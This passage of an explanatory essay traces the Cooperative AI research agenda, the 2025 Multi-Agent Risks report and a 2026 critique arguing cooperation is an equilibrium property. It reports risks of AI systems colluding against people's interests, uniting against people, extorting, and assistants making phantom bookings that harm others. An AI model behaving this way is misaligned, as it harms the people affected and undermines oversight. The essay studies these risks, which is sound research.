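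*AI Alignment* (2023), another survey, calls commitment one of the "four pillars" of cooperative AI and connects it with Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond, as when a driver in Chicken visibly throws out the steering wheel. The survey makes real use of the concept, but it places cooperative AI inside alignment, and Dafoe and colleagues had wanted to keep the two fields distinct.

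*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) changes the meaning of cooperative AI further. It describes agents that would help strangers, return favours and care whether others reach their goals. Dafoe's faithful delegate needs none of these dispositions. The paper also expresses the hope that cooperative AI systems will join forces to restrain power-seeking ones, and it proposes limiting research that makes AI more capable in general. Those limits matter because AI systems that can unite against a dangerous system could use the same skill against people.

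By 2026 the agenda had reached well beyond computer science. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites it, as does *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), which draws on research in economics and management. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites both the agenda and the *Nature* comment, along with a classic psychology experiment on why bystanders fail to help and an economics article on why organisations fail. These citations show that the agenda is known in these fields, but not that researchers there use its four capabilities, as Larson and Li do. A citation count would not distinguish papers that use the capabilities from those that only cite the agenda.

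The name "Cooperative AI" still puzzled some newcomers. Commenters on a forum post titled *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner* discussed what overlap, if any, the field has with AI safety.

### From four capabilities to ten risks

In February 2025 the Foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Lewis Hammond led its 44 authors, who included Hughes, Leibo and Larson from the agenda, as well as Clifton, Conitzer and Oesterheld. The report focused on what can go wrong when many advanced AI systems interact, whereas the agenda had focused on what agents need in order to cooperate.

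They divide the possible failures into three modes. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two cooks in Overcooked block each other's way. Conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when both drivers in Chicken go straight. Collusion means that agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as the pricing programs did. Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures. The two schemes line up roughly like this:

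| Risk in the 2025 scheme | What goes wrong | Nearest capability in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents fail to reach a shared goal | Understanding, communication, institutions |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals miss or destroy joint gains | All four, especially commitment |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate against others' interests | None (the agenda lists it as a possible harm) |
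| Information asymmetries | Agents hide or lack important information | Understanding, communication |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or make harmful commitments | Commitment |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through a group | None |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | None |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | None |
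| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that its members lack | None |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack or be attacked | None |

The rows without a counterpart are mostly about large groups. The agenda's four capabilities are easiest to see in games between two players, but such games can't show how errors spread through a group. Suppose 20 AI systems pass messages along a chain and each garbles 3% of the messages it receives. Each system looks reliable when tested alone, but only about 54% of messages will get through intact ($0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$), and better bargaining would not fix this.

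In the agenda, Dafoe and colleagues defined social intelligence as an ability of groups and wanted to increase it. But Hammond and colleagues, writing about emergent agency, warn that systems that are harmless on their own could together acquire dangerous abilities or goals that no single system has.

They also take a more cautious view of commitment. Their concerns include extortion and commitments made by mistake, and one remedy they list is to limit agents' power to commit. This would protect the target in Clifton's threat game, but a general limit would also prevent Row from making the conditional promise that makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Designers would need to block threats while still allowing such promises.

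Hammond and colleagues no longer treat institutions as a separate category, as the 2020 agenda did, but as remedies, such as conventions to prevent miscoordination and rules that help agents trust one another. They leave out alignment because it is already a problem with a single system. Their largest omission is the good that interacting AI systems might do, which they acknowledge they almost entirely neglect. This includes help with cooperation, the part of the 2020 programme that Shah liked best.

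A list of risks has one clear advantage over the agenda: it counts harmful cooperation as a failure, so it doesn't rely on the hypothesis that widespread cooperative skill is beneficial overall. The three price-fixing firms, which cooperate by the agenda's definition, would count as colluding under such a list, but somebody still has to decide where cooperation is unwanted.

### Criticism and revision

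It is hard to find sustained criticism of the agenda from social scientists, philosophers or the older community of multi-agent systems researchers. This may be partly because the agenda borrows heavily from their work and makes few claims they could test. People close to the field have raised more searching challenges. Dafoe himself co-wrote the paper on normative disagreement, and Conitzer and Oesterheld argued that game theory needed new foundations before it could support the programme.

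Leibo, another co-author of the agenda, helped write a more direct challenge, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026). They argue that cooperation is "an equilibrium property" that arises when many people and machines respond to one another, not an extra capability that developers can scale up. They call AI development "solipsistic" when it treats the world as something that doesn't react.

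In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ turns situation $s$ into situation $s'$, and it does not depend on the agent's policy $\pi$. Once developers release a system, however, other people and machines observe it and adapt. The chance then depends on the policy too, written $P_\pi(s'|s,a)$, so a system that did well on past data may do badly after others adapt to it.

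One example involves AI assistants that make phantom restaurant bookings. Suppose 100 groups of diners want 100 tables. If one assistant books two tables and later drops one, its user gains a choice and others suffer little harm. If every assistant does this, the first 50 groups book all 100 tables, leaving 50 tables empty and 50 groups without a table. The tactic would have looked successful in a test using last year's bookings, when nobody else did this.

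Trivedi and colleagues therefore want tests in which the other participants adapt to the system being tested. This makes it hard for researchers to compare scores, because each new model changes the conditions of its own test. The group says that no existing method meets all its requirements. It also wants developers to treat institutions as part of the design and to check whether AI weakens the human skills that oversight depends on.

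Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a very capable system could predict how everyone will adapt, because no past data describe a world containing the new system, people may change their behaviour in response to the prediction, and there are too many participants to model. Even a perfect prediction would not give the people affected a chance to contest the decision.

The point about people reacting to predictions is weaker than it looks, because a predicted equilibrium can still hold after it is announced, since nobody gains by departing from it alone. For example, telling drivers that everyone will keep left gives them a reason to keep left. The greater difficulty is that keeping right would work equally well, so knowing that people will adapt may not be enough to predict which equilibrium they will reach. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects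 good equilibria and avoids bad ones.

This definition handles price-fixing better than the agenda's. Competition between firms can count as cooperation at the level of society if it leads to a good result, while a cartel that harms customers need not count. But using the definition requires specifying which equilibria are good, and reasonable people can disagree about that, as the concert game showed.

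Capabilities still matter even if cooperation is a property of equilibria. Two stag hunters who can talk may reach a better equilibrium than two who can't, and the ability to make conditional promises can create a new equilibrium. The agenda's planner's perspective also already covered whole populations. The new paper is more persuasive as a warning against training and testing agents in isolation. According to the paper, the older work on cooperation remains peripheral to how developers build their main models. If so, the agenda's original complaint still applies.

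Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that competition will teach AI systems to cooperate. Reputation and punishment work when partners can recognise one another, but a company can retrain a system or hide who is responsible for it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) starts from a similar problem. People can create and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose, and others may have no reason to believe its promises. The paper develops ways for language-model agents to negotiate and carry out their own contracts. It describes contracts as relatively little explored in cooperative AI, more than five years after the agenda made commitment one of its four capabilities.
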